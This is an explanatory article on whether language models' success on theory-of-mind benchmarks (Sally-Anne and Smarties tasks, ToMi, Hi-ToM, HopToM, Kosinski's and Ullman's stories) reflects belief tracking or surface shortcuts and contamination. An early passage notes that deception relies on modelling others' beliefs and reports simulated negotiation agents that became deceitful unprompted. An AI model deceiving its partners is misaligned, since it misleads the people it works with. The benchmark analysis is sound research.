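# Theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models: do they measure mental-state reasoning or surface cues?

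## False-belief tests, shortcuts and contamination

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge, desires, intentions and emotions to others and to use them to explain or predict what they do. The psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in 1978, in a paper on whether chimpanzees have this ability, and developmental psychologists later built tests to find the age at which children acquire it. In the early 2020s, researchers began giving those tests, and many new ones like them, to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from huge collections of text to predict what comes next. A benchmark is a fixed set of such test items with known right answers. Language models now do well on the classic items, but people dispute what a high score means, since a model could reach it by working out what the characters believe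 or by picking up regularities in how people write the test stories.

Theory of mind in language models has practical uses and risks. Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gives the examples of a self-driving car that anticipates what pedestrians intend and a household assistant that tracks the different mental states of the people it serves. Ma, Sansom and colleagues (2023), in *Towards A Holistic Landscape of Situated Theory of Mind*, add collaboration, where partners plan a task together. A speaker who can tell what a listener already believes can tailor an explanation to it, but also a sales pitch. Deception depends on this ability even more directly because, as Keller and Eisenmann (2026) point out in *Understanding Large Language Models*, deceiving someone on purpose means making that person's false belief a step in one's own plan. In the simulated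 negotiations of *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, agents with theory of mind became deceitful and sceptical of each other, although nobody had built in those traits.

### The two classic tasks

Most of the tests derive from two experiments with children. Both are false-belief tasks, in which a character's belief differs from the facts and the child must report the belief or the action that follows from it. The belief has to be false because, if the character were right about where an object is, a child could answer correctly by giving its actual location, without considering what the character believes.

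Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised the unexpected-transfer task in 1983. In this task, someone moves an object while a character is away. The best-known version is the Sally-Anne test of Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith (1985). Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk, and Anne moves the marble to her own box. The child must say where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, but most children under four say the box.

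Experimenters usually add two control questions. The reality question asks where the marble is now (the box), and the memory question asks where it was at the start (the basket). A child who has lost track of the story will get one of them wrong, and so will a child who answers "basket" to the belief question only because she never noticed the move. *Procedural Metacognition and False Belief Understanding in 3- to 5-Year-Old Children* gave credit for the belief question only to children who answered both control questions correctly.

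The unexpected-contents task, or Smarties test, uses a container that holds something other than its label or appearance suggests. In Kosinski's version for language models, a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam finds the bag, which she has never seen before, and reads the label without looking inside. The model then completes two sentences. One, in which Sam opens the bag and sees what it is full of, tests whether the model gets the actual contents right (popcorn). The other, in which Sam phones a friend to say what she has just found, tests whether it gets her belief right (chocolate). The children's version differs slightly because the child has just been fooled by the Smarties box herself, and some experimenters ask her what she thought was inside before she opened it. The model is given the bag's true contents in the first sentence, so there is no earlier mistake to ask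 it about.

Questions about what Sally or Sam thinks concern first-order belief. A second-order question concerns what one person believes about another's mind, such as where Anne thinks Sally will look. In the plain story the answer is "the basket" again, so the question is a poor test of second-order reasoning. It becomes a better test if Sally watches through the window and Anne does not notice. Sally will then look in the box, but Anne thinks she will look in the basket, so getting both answers right requires tracking their beliefs separately. Questions can have more levels, as in "I think that you believe that she knows", and Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) wrote items up to the sixth order in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*. All of these questions require a prediction (literal theory of mind). Testing whether a model also acts well towards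 a particular partner (functional theory of mind) requires a different task, usually a game.

### A rule that passes every false-belief item

A shortcut is a rule based on surface features of the items that gives right answers without representing anyone's mental state. For example, suppose a benchmark has 100 stories like Sally's, each with two containers and one belief question. A program that doesn't represent Sally at all could work out which container holds the object and name the other one. If all 100 items are false-belief items, the program would score 100%.

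If half the stories are replaced with true-belief controls, matched items in which the character's belief is correct, the program's score drops to 50%. In one such control, Sally stays in the room and watches Anne move the marble, so the right answer is now the box, but the program still answers "the basket". Joint scoring gives credit only when every question in a linked set is answered correctly. If each false-belief story is paired with its true-belief control and scored this way, the program scores 0% because it gets one answer in every pair wrong.

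| Way of answering the belief question | All items false-belief | Half true-belief controls | Pairs, both must be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the container that does not hold the object | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Name the container that holds the object | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Pick at random | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Work out what the character believes | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The same unchanged program produced both the 100% and the 0% in the top row. The reality and memory questions would not have exposed it either. The program must track the object's current location to apply its rule, so it would pass the reality question, and it could also store the starting location to answer the memory question. These questions screen out children who were not listening, but they do little to detect a test-taker that reads the story correctly and then applies the wrong kind of rule.

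Kosinski's original test set was close to the toy case. In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) noted that it contained only false-belief scenarios, and wrote true-belief versions of the unexpected-contents items to make the comparison fairer. Kosinski later added controls as well, because a respondent could otherwise pass by assuming that the protagonist must be wrong. He now counts a task as solved only when a model gets all 16 linked answers right, which random guessing between two words would achieve once in 65,536 attempts.

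However, joint scoring magnifies the effect of occasional errors. A model that gets each answer right 95% of the time, independently of the others, would get all 16 answers in a set right only about 44% of the time. A joint score of 44% therefore does not show that a model loses track of the belief in more than half the stories, since a model that follows nearly every story and makes only occasional mistakes could get the same score.

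Controls also catch only the rules that their designers had in mind. A more sophisticated program could name the first container if the character leaves before the move, and the second otherwise. It would score 100% in every column of the table. This rule is less clearly a shortcut, because it responds to the event that makes Sally's belief false and so goes partway towards tracking beliefs. But it gives the wrong answer if Anne phones Sally to tell her about the move, and a benchmark without such a story will not distinguish the rule from belief tracking.

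Other shortcuts don't depend on who was in the room. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) imagine a story in which Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model could say that Anne will look in the kitchen only because forks are usually kept there. They also mention multiple-choice tests in which the right option shares more words with the question than the wrong ones do. Some of these shortcuts are easy to remove. If a second version of the story starts with the fork in the bedroom, knowing where forks are usually kept no longer helps. Kosinski swaps popcorn and chocolate for the same reason, and also uses each word equally often in the story.

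### Old items and old patterns

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It is a serious worry for false-belief tests because psychologists have been publishing Sally-Anne stories for forty years, and training data taken from the internet probably includes many of them, with the answers. Ma and colleagues add that many researchers have tested models with identical or only slightly altered prompts, and that outsiders cannot check for overlap without access to the training data.

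The obvious defence against contamination is to write new stories. Kosinski had a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis write the original ones in August 2021, and used models whose training data ended before September of that year. Hu and colleagues describe a form of contamination that new stories do not prevent, which they call "training away". Researchers publish a story that a model fails, or submit it through the company's interface, and the model passes after the company updates it on that story. They compare this to a program that answers multiplication problems by looking them up in a table, and adds a line to the table whenever it gets one wrong. Its score keeps rising, but it never learns to multiply. They recommend testing openly available models, which do not change once downloaded.

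A shortcut is a different problem, because a model can use a pattern it has seen often to solve an item it has never seen. Shapira and colleagues set two stories side by side. In one, a bottle is full of beer but labelled "wine", and Mark, who has never seen it before, reads the label. In the other, a hard drive holds only audio files but is labelled "video files", and a newly hired engineer, who has never seen it before, reads the label. The stories share few nouns, but their clauses match almost one for one. A model that had learned from the first story to answer with whatever is on the label would also get the second right. This is why Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter replying to Kosinski, ask for tests with "radically different patterns (not just novel particulars)".

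In the toy benchmark, a model that had memorised all 100 stories and their answers would score 100% even with joint scoring, provided the true-belief twins were also in its training data. New stories would lower that model's score but not that of the program that always names the other container. A benchmark therefore needs both new stories and controls, and a claim to have dealt with one problem is little evidence that the other has been solved. The problems are related, however, because training on many published false-belief stories is a likely way for a model to learn the shortcut.

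### Matching answers and matching the computation

Even if a benchmark solved all of these problems, whether a high score showed theory of mind would depend on what the phrase means. Hu and colleagues argue that researchers disagree partly because they define it differently. A person observes an action *A* and infers a mental state *M* by a mental process *f*. A model receives a description of the same action and produces an answer *M′* by a process *f′*. Theory of mind could require the model to give the same answers as people (*M* = *M′*) or to use the same kind of computation (*f* = *f′*), and a benchmark score is direct evidence only about the answers.

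They illustrate the gap with the mirror test, in which an experimenter puts a red dot on the forehead of a child or an animal and shows them a mirror. Touching their own forehead, rather than the reflection, counts as a sign of self-recognition. An engineer who knows about the test could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot appears in view. The robot would pass, but in an uninteresting way. It would be odd to conclude from this that the robot recognises itself, or that the test is uninformative about children.

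That second conclusion matters because *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) traces the dispute to a dilemma posed by Kosinski: either accept the tests and conclude that the models have theory of mind, or deny that they have it and rethink the tests. The psychologist Tomer Ullman took neither option, holding that one can trust the tests in people and remain sceptical of a machine that passes them. The robot shows why this position is consistent. The value of a pass as evidence depends on how else that particular test-taker could have produced it, and a language model may have learned from published work on the tests, which a four-year-old has not read.

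The distinction also explains how researchers can disagree about the same results. Kosinski, who raised the possibility that theory of mind had emerged as a by-product of language training, compares models' answers with people's, as do Street and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 performed at adult level overall. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed the popcorn story so that Sam should no longer believe the label, and Shapira and colleagues built a larger set of such changes. A model might get the ordinary popcorn story right but fail when the bag is transparent. It may well still match people's answers often enough over a whole benchmark to reach a human-level score. But the failure casts doubt on how it reached the right answer to the ordinary story, because someone who had been following what Sam could see would not have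 been misled by a transparent bag. Hu and colleagues think both sides can be right, each by its own definition.

They prefer the computation. Kosinski, citing Alan Turing, had already argued that a machine that behaves as if it had theory of mind matters regardless of what is going on inside it. That is partly right for someone choosing a household assistant, but a lookup table for multiplication fails on any problem nobody has entered, and an assistant will spend most of its time in situations that no benchmark contained. How a model gets its answers is some of the best evidence about what it will do in those situations.

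The computational standard is hard to apply, partly because psychologists have not settled what *f* is in people. Hu and colleagues list three candidates: reasoning backwards from a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions, simulating the other person with one's own decision-making, and inferring mental states more or less directly from visible features. A wrong answer on an altered story also doesn't prove that the model uses a different process. The model may have failed to connect transparent plastic with being able to see inside, which is a gap in its knowledge of the physical world. People also do somewhat worse on the altered stories.

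Right answers have the same weakness. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out more generally that a person and a model can make the same choices through different processes. One way to investigate a model's process is to look inside it. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) examined the internals of two openly available models and found that they pass false-belief tests using general mechanisms that also handle outdated photographs and copied variables in computer code.

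## Belief-tracking stories made from templates: ToMi and Hi-ToM

Scripts generated the first large false-belief tests for machines, because training a question-answering system takes thousands of examples. Researchers wrote a few sentence patterns, and a program filled in the names, objects and containers. In *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering*, Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues (2018) generated stories in which Anne moves milk from the fridge to the pantry. The stories are of three types: true-belief, false-belief and second-order false-belief. In the third type, Sally leaves before the move, then returns after Anne has gone and sees the milk in the pantry, so Anne is wrong about what Sally thinks. The questions cover memory, reality, first-order belief and second-order belief.

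Nematzadeh and colleagues trained four small neural networks on these stories, all much simpler than today's language models. With one episode per story, the best version of each network answered every question correctly. With several episodes per story, overall accuracy was between 82% and 94%, below the 95% they required for a pass. Inserting irrelevant sentences at random also lowered accuracy, even in single-episode stories, where one network fell from 100% to 88%.

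This suggests that the networks relied partly on the position of sentences in the story. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering* (2019), Le, Boureau and Nickel argued that regularities in the set let a model answer without any theory of mind. Among the sample stories, the true-belief story has four lines, the false-belief story five and the second-order story seven. A program could therefore identify the type of story just by counting lines, and the type determines whether the answer to each question is the first container or the second.

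Their replacement, ToMi, shuffles the order of events. Its shortest stories have five sentences, and in the last two, one character moves the object and another leaves. The result is a false-belief story if the character leaves before the move and a true-belief story otherwise. In longer stories, the character who left may come back or enter a different room, and the mover may leave too. A third character can enter and leave at random points, and up to two irrelevant sentences about characters' likes or dislikes can appear anywhere. The generator discards surplus stories until it has equal numbers of the three types.

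### One story, line by line

Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, give a ToMi story with blanks for the object and the second container. Filled in with a hat and a box, and slightly reworded, it runs:

1. Oliver goes into the front yard.
2. Ethan goes into the front yard.
3. Liam goes into the kitchen.
4. The hat is in the basket.
5. Ethan leaves the front yard.
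6. Ethan goes into the kitchen.
7. Oliver puts the hat in the box.

A simple procedure answers all four kinds of question. It keeps one record of where the hat really is and one for each character of where that character thinks it is. A character's record changes only when that character witnesses an event. Second-order questions need a further record for each pair of characters, such as where Oliver thinks Ethan thinks the hat is, which changes only when both witness the event.

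| After line | Really | Oliver thinks | Ethan thinks | Oliver thinks Ethan thinks | Ethan thinks Oliver thinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | basket | basket | basket | basket | basket |
| 6 | basket | basket | basket | basket | basket |
| 7 | box | box | basket | basket | basket |

At line 4 Oliver and Ethan are both in the front yard, so "basket" goes into all of their records. Liam is in the kitchen and gets no entry. The hat stays in the basket during lines 5 and 6, but these lines mean that Ethan will miss whatever happens next in the yard. At line 7 Oliver is the only witness, so the procedure changes only his own record and the record of reality. The answer to the memory question is the basket, and the answer to the reality question is the box. Ethan will look in the basket, and Oliver expects him to.

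Sclar and colleagues automated a version of this procedure. Their program builds the records, picks the one the question is about, and gives a language model only the sentences it was built from, with the simpler question "Where is the hat?" This raised the accuracy on ToMi of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, by 38 percentage points, to 92%.

Cruder rules also get this story right. One is to answer every belief question with the starting container. Another is to check whether Ethan left before the move. A third is to ignore the outer name in a second-order question and answer as if it asked only where Ethan will look. The other two story types separate these rules from the full procedure:

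| Question | Ethan leaves, then Oliver moves the hat | Oliver moves the hat, then Ethan leaves | As in the first column, but Oliver then leaves and Ethan returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where was the hat at the beginning? | basket | basket | basket |
| Where is the hat really? | box | box | box |
| Where will Ethan look? | basket | box | box |
| Where does Oliver think Ethan will look? | basket | box | basket |

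The starting-container rule fails in the second column. The other two rules work there but fail in the third column, where Ethan left before the move but has since seen the box, so his own belief no longer matches the one Oliver attributes to him. The rule that ignores the outer name also fails on the original story if the question is where Ethan thinks Oliver will look, because Oliver would look in the box and Ethan doesn't know that. Adding a condition for each of these cases could fix the rules, but applying them would then require tracking who saw what, which is all the full procedure does.

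### Questions with doubtful answers

The third column depends on Ethan seeing the hat in the box when he walks back into the yard. Nematzadeh and colleagues made all containers transparent for this reason, but their stories don't mention it. ToMi needs the same convention, since nothing else in its stories would let a character learn of the move without the mover knowing. Yet Sclar and colleagues describe ToMi's containers as opaque. Anyone who pictures an ordinary closed box will reasonably answer "basket" to the third question in that column and be marked wrong.

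The stories also don't say which room a container is in. In a small study by Sclar and colleagues, people answered where Ethan thinks the object is. ToMi's label is the basket in both versions of the story, and people's answers agreed with it 80% of the time with a hat and a box but 20% of the time with an apple and a pantry. Pantries are usually in or near kitchens, and Ethan is in the kitchen, so people concluded that he would know about the move. A model that gave the human answer to the pantry story would appear to have failed to track Ethan's belief.

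Other researchers found wrong labels on second-order questions. Later studies such as *Think Twice* (2023) and *TimeToM* (2024) use a corrected ToMi, with new labels for those questions and a sentence stating where each container is. The original labels are still a problem. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran a belief-tracking program over 1,998 second-order questions from one release of ToMi. The program's answers matched the official ones on all 550 questions that the release classes as requiring theory of mind, but on only 68% of the other 1,448. The roughly 460 disagreements make up nearly a quarter of the total. Some may come from differences in convention rather than mistakes, but they would lower a model's score in the same way.

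### Hi-ToM: more characters, and lies

ToMi stops at second-order belief and usually has about three characters and two containers. *HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extended the format to fourth-order questions. Its stories have five characters, about seven containers and an average of 26 lines, compared with nine in ToMi. Each story has one to three chapters and comes with five questions, ranging from where the object really is to where A thinks B thinks C thinks D thinks it is. The model chooses from 15 containers, so guessing would get about 7% right.

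In one sample story, Emma, Charlotte, Benjamin, Aiden and Isabella enter a workshop where a pear is in a red treasure chest. They leave one at a time, in that order. Emma moves the pear to a blue suitcase before going, Charlotte and Benjamin don't move it, Aiden moves it to a blue crate, and Isabella puts it back in the treasure chest. Once everyone is outside, Aiden publicly claims that the pear is in a blue drawer.

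Half of the stories contain messages like Aiden's, all of them deceptive. Hi-ToM includes them partly because in earlier sets the answer was always the object's original or final location. Under the assumptions listed after each story, characters tend to lie, but a listener trusts a speaker who left the room later than the listener did. Charlotte left before Aiden, so she now thinks the pear is in the drawer. Isabella left after him and ignores his claim. Aiden still believes the pear is in the crate, where he put it.

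What Aiden thinks Isabella believes is harder to settle. The paper adds an assumption that speakers expect every listener to believe them, which makes the drawer the answer. But the list the models receive omits this assumption and includes the rule that everyone knows the order in which people left. Under that list, Aiden should realise that Isabella won't trust him, so the answer would be the crate.

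### Accuracy by order

In the original study, run in June 2023, GPT-4 answered about 59% of the questions correctly, and the other three models did worse. He and colleagues also used joint scoring, where an answer counts only if the model also got every lower-order question about the same story right. On this measure, accuracy fell from nearly perfect on the reality question to nearly zero at fourth order. Part of that fall comes from the scoring method, since a model must answer five questions about a story correctly to succeed at fourth order. GPT-4's ordinary accuracy at fourth order stayed above 20%, noticeably above chance. Asking the models to reason step by step made little difference.

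GPT-4 gave the same answer to the fourth-order question as to the first-order one 60% of the time, although the correct answers matched in only 22% of cases. It seems to have often answered an easier question than the one it was asked.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of them, by theory-of-mind order.

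| Model | Reality | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.9 | 69.2 | 57.1 | 40.8 | 38.3 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 99.6 | 91.2 | 73.3 | 62.5 | 46.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 97.9 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 63.3 | 60.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 98.8 | 76.2 | 50.8 | 29.2 | 19.6 |

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before answering, and Gong and colleagues conclude that long deliberation harms performance on these tasks. DeepSeek-R1's errors clustered in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters. But they capped most models' output at 2,048 tokens (word fragments), or around 8,000 characters of English, so many of those responses may have been cut off before reaching an answer. This could also explain why a small reasoning model's score rose from 48% to 71% when they stopped it after 1,500 tokens and made it answer. DeepSeek-R1's low fourth-order score is therefore weak evidence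 about its ability to track nested beliefs.

Newer models do better. Using step-by-step prompting but not the models' extended thinking modes, You and colleagues measured overall Hi-ToM accuracy of 80.3% for GPT-6 Sol, 79.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, 70.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and 62.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Hi-ToM also has a labelling problem, so even a perfect reasoner might not score 100%. The dataset includes every question twice, once for each style of prompt, and You et al. found that the two copies have different official answers for 138 of the 600 questions. None of these are reality or first-order questions, but 55 of the 120 fourth-order questions are affected. A model that gives the same answer to both copies of every question can score at most 88.5% overall and 77% at fourth order. Some of the apparent decline in accuracy at higher orders therefore comes from inconsistent labels.

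### How deep the deep questions are

A fourth-order question may also need much less than fourth-order reasoning. Without Aiden's lie, the question "Where does Isabella think Aiden thinks Charlotte thinks Emma thinks the pear is?" has the same answer as a first-order question about Emma alone. The record for this chain changes only when all four characters witness an event, and Emma left first, so the answer is the blue suitcase, where the pear was when she left. In any single chapter without messages, a model only needs to find which of the named characters left first and recall where the object was then.

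You et al. developed a measure for this called effective order. They take a question one name at a time and count the different events that settle the answers. In the hat story, line 7 settles what Oliver thinks and line 4 settles what Oliver thinks Ethan thinks, so the second-order question has an effective order of two. If Oliver instead moved the hat before Ethan left, that single event would settle both answers, and the effective order would be one. By this measure, only 36.2% of ToMi's second-order questions and 2.5% of Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions have the depth their wording suggests.

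This may help explain why DeepSeek-V3 scored about as well at fourth order as at first. It also fits a result from *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025), in which a small model trained on Hi-ToM without its fourth-order questions scored 94.2% on those questions but only 73.3% on first-order ones. The problem also appears outside templates. GPT-4 matched adults on the handwritten sixth-order test by Street and colleagues, but You and colleagues found no statement in it with an effective order above three.

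They then wrote a new set, HopToM, in which every question in the main part has full effective order. When four current models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, their average accuracy fell from 73.5% at first order to 20.0% at fourth. With extended thinking, their fourth-order average was 60.5%. Twenty people who could not reread the stories scored 6.7% at fourth order, so failing these questions is little evidence of whether someone has an ordinary theory of mind. Accuracy also depended heavily on the answer format. On the narrative version, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 34.0% when it had to produce its own answer and 92.4% when it could choose among seven options.

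### Bookkeeping and social understanding

One objection to all of these tests is that they measure memory and bookkeeping as much as social understanding. The tracking procedure supports this objection because it solves the hat story without using Oliver's reason for moving the hat or Ethan's reason for wanting it. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a 2021 tracker that assumes characters know only about things in their current location, take their latest information to be correct, and assume that everyone else works the same way. Hi-ToM adds trust, but determines it with a rule about who left the room last, which is not how people usually decide whether to believe a known liar.

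The 2018 results also suggest this. The network with the highest overall accuracy, 94%, answered only 40% of the memory questions correctly in true-belief stories. Remembering where the milk was at the beginning requires no reasoning about anyone's mind, but a system that cannot do it will also struggle with questions about a character who believes the milk is still there.

Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026), in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, studied this difficulty in conversations. They had a language model play both sides of a dialogue in which a speaker's belief changes at a planned point. In their example, Alex assumes that a restaurant takes same-day bookings, then learns that it requires 24 hours' notice. The questions ask what Alex believes now, what Alex believed before, and when the belief changed. Averaged over six models, accuracy was 63.9% for the current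 belief and 27.7% for the earlier one, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Accuracy on false-belief questions was 44.7%.

Two of the smaller models scored only 12% and 16% on earlier beliefs. A model that had lost the information would guess and score about 25%, so something was drawing these two towards a wrong option. In the restaurant example, the current belief is one of the wrong options, which fits the paper's explanation that recent information displaces earlier information. But all six models were small or older, the largest Llama model still scored 41%, and nobody has tested people on the same questions. The dialogues also mark each change of mind with phrases such as "Actually" or "I just realised", which may make the changes unusually easy to spot.

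Memory probably doesn't explain all of the errors, though. In HopToM, 75% of the wrong fourth-order answers from one openly available model, Gemma 4 31B, were correct answers to a shorter version of the question, with one or more of the inner names left off. The model had often given a location that the story supported, but for the wrong chain of people. Keeping those chains apart is also bookkeeping, but it means tracking who knows what, and a person who couldn't do that would have trouble following a conversation among several friends.

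Existing tests make it hard to say how much each part contributes. Hi-ToM dropped the memory question, and its reality question asks only for the object's final location, which models almost always get right. Nguyen and colleagues ask only about mental states, so their results cannot show whether the same models would forget an outdated fact as easily as an outdated belief. A matched control would be easy to write. "Where was the pear when Emma left the workshop?" has the same answer as the four-name question about Isabella, Aiden, Charlotte and Emma and depends on the same line of the story, but it doesn't mention what anyone thinks. If a model missed both questions, the problem would be memory or reading. If it missed only the longer one, the problem would be the nested beliefs or the wording used to ask about them.

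## Kosinski's false-belief stories and the altered versions models failed

Kosinski tested language models on 40 short tasks that a research assistant wrote by hand, rather than on thousands of template-generated stories with the same few plots. Twenty tasks were about unexpected contents and 20 about unexpected transfer. He published the first results in February 2023 under the title *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*. A GPT-3 model from 2020 solved about 40% of the tasks, which Kosinski compared to the performance of children aged three and a half, and a model from January 2022 solved 70%. The newest model, a version of GPT-3.5 called davinci-003, solved 90%. Within weeks, Ullman made the same model fail by changing a few words in two of the stories. Researchers still disagree about how much to conclude from those failures.

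### Sixteen answers for one task

For the 2024 journal version, Kosinski added three true-belief controls to each task. In the controls for the popcorn task, Sam opens the bag and looks inside, or the label correctly reads "popcorn", or a cousin she trusts tells her by phone what is in the bag. In one transfer task, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. In the controls, John watches the move, or Mark phones him about it, or Mark only plays with the cat and returns it to the basket.

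The original story and its three controls each have a reversed version, for a total of eight stories. Each story has one question about the facts and one about the belief, and a model must answer all 16 correctly.

GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, including 90% of those about contents and 60% of those about transfer. Davinci-003 solved 20%. Kosinski puts GPT-4 level with six-year-olds, using averages from a meta-analysis of 178 studies. The comparison is probably unfair to GPT-4 because experimenters usually score children less strictly. If its errors were independent, GPT-4 would need to get about 98% of individual answers right to solve 75% of the tasks.

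Fixing flaws that reviewers had noticed in the stories lowered davinci-003's score from 90% to 60%, and adding the controls lowered it to 20%. Kosinski takes the second drop as a sign that the controls detect models that rely on superficial patterns. But the controls also raised the number of right answers needed to pass a task from four to 16. A model that got all four right in 60% of tasks, and was just as good at true-belief stories, would get all 16 right in only about 13% of tasks (0.6⁴) if its errors were independent. Davinci-003 did slightly better than that, so the second drop is weak evidence that it had been answering as if the protagonist is always wrong. The drop to 60% is harder to explain this way, because it came from changes in wording.

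Kosinski also gave GPT-4 the popcorn story one sentence at a time and sampled 1,000 completions at each step. After the opening sentence, which puts popcorn in the bag, GPT-4 almost always had Sam tell her friend about popcorn. "Chocolate" became more likely when the misleading label appeared, and nearly certain once it was clear that Sam had not looked inside. Either a model that tracked Sam's belief or one that had learned how such stories usually go would behave like this. Even in the control where Sam opens the bag and looks inside, "chocolate" came up 11.5% of the time.

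### Eight small changes

Ullman altered the popcorn and cat stories from the first version in four ways each, so that the character should no longer hold the false belief. The tables give the probabilities that GPT-3.5 assigned to the answer that was correct in the original story.

| Popcorn story: probability of "chocolate" | What Sam believes is in the bag | What Sam loves eating |
|---|---|---|
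| Unaltered | 99% | 82% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 78% |
| A friend she trusts has told her it contains popcorn | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 63% |

| Cat story: probability of the starting place | Where he thinks the cat is | Where he will look |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98% | 98% |
| Both containers are transparent | 94% | 90% |
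| The cat is on the containers, not in them | 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones John to say he is going to move the cat | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | 54% |

The middle column barely changes. Making the bag transparent lowered the probability that Sam believes it holds chocolate by only four percentage points. The question about Mark is the simplest of the eight, since he put the cat in the box himself, but GPT-3.5 still answered that he thinks it is in the basket. Ullman suggests that a model that has seen many Sally-Anne stories may have learned to predict that people will look wherever the object isn't.

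The right-hand column is less consistent. In the transparent-bag story, GPT-3.5 favoured "popcorn" over "chocolate", 58% to 36%, when the question was about what Sam loves eating. Ullman had first reported "chocolate" for this question too, then traced that result to an accidental double space in the prompt. With the extra space, "chocolate" was again the more likely answer, at 53%. An answer that depends on a stray space is poor evidence of either belief tracking or a fixed rule.

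Some of the items have problems. If Sam can't read the label or see into the bag, she has no reason to believe that it holds chocolate or popcorn, so neither answer is right. The altered cat stories still say that John doesn't know what happened while he was away, which is true but hints that he is wrong about the cat. It is also unclear whether "will look" means when he comes through the door or after he has seen the cat through the plastic. Ullman tried to address this by having John look carefully around the room in one version and leaving the cat's tail sticking out of the box in another, but GPT-3.5 still got both wrong.

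### Weighing a failure against an average

Ullman argues against treating failures on two altered stories out of 40 as outliers and averaging them with the successes. In his analogy, a machine correctly answers 100 questions such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7, then fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average is above 99%, but that doesn't mean it is 99% of the way to knowing how to multiply. Someone who had learned the general method could apply it to larger numbers, so the failure suggests that the machine had memorised the small products.

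Kosinski replies that a model's failures on some tasks do not prove that there are none it can solve. This misses Ullman's main point, which is about how the model solved the tasks it got right. Kosinski has a stronger case when he objects that eight hand-picked examples cannot show how common the failures are. Ullman did not report every variation he tried, so the published eight could be the ones on which the model did worst.

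The multiplication analogy also works only if the harder problem requires nothing except the method. A child who multiplies correctly on paper may well get 213 × 261 wrong in her head because she loses track of the carried digits. A model's failure on an altered story is informative only if it is systematic and the story doesn't require another ability that the model might lack.

The failures Ullman found also bear on Kosinski's dilemma, that either these models have theory of mind or psychologists need to rethink the tests. Ullman answers first that GPT-3.5 did not really pass. He also argues that a pass can mean less for a machine than for a child, which would hold even for a model that passed every test. If a sensor at a shop door triggers a recording of "have a nice day", a customer can ignore it without being rude, but it would be rude to ignore a shop assistant who said the same words.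 The customer is right to treat the two differently because they know how the words were produced. Researchers likewise know that a child has heard far less language than a model has read, and have reason to think that the two work differently, so they can interpret the same test result differently.

Ullman therefore recommends starting from a strong presumption that a language model has no theory of mind, especially since people readily see minds in clouds and wind. He still thinks a machine could have one. The difficulty is that no test score alone could overturn this presumption, which makes evidence about internal mechanisms, like that of Sahin and colleagues, more important.

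In the revised paper, Kosinski argues in the other direction with a thought experiment. Each neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain is replaced with a small room in which a clerk follows written instructions, and the whole behaves exactly as before. No clerk understands Chinese, but Kosinski thinks the whole would, and that theory of mind could likewise emerge in a large enough artificial network. If this is right, the simplicity of a model's parts is no reason to deny that it has theory of mind. But the argument doesn't help decide whether passing these 40 tasks is good evidence that a particular model has it.

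### How common the failures were

Shapira and colleagues set out to measure what Ullman had shown by example. Their set, Adv-CSFB, has 183 items built from Kosinski's 40 stories. It contains the originals, true-belief versions of the contents stories, and up to four altered versions of each story, following Ullman's changes. One researcher wrote each item and another checked it. The results for the transfer stories, averaged over the two belief questions, were:

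| Transfer stories | Davinci-002 (January 2022) | GPT-4 (March 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Original false-belief stories | lower than GPT-4 | 97.5% |
| Someone tells the character about the move | lower than GPT-4 | 83.3% |
| The question is about the person who moved the object | 93.8% | 68.8% |
| The object is on the containers, not in them | 71.4% | 0% |
| The containers are transparent | 66.7% | 0% |

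This answers Kosinski's complaint about hand-picked examples, at least for GPT-4 and these two changes. Guessing between two containers would score about 50%, so a score of 0% means something steered the model away from the right answer every time. However, each row covers at most 20 stories, and GPT-4 sometimes gave replies such as "both" or "none of the above", which also lower a score.

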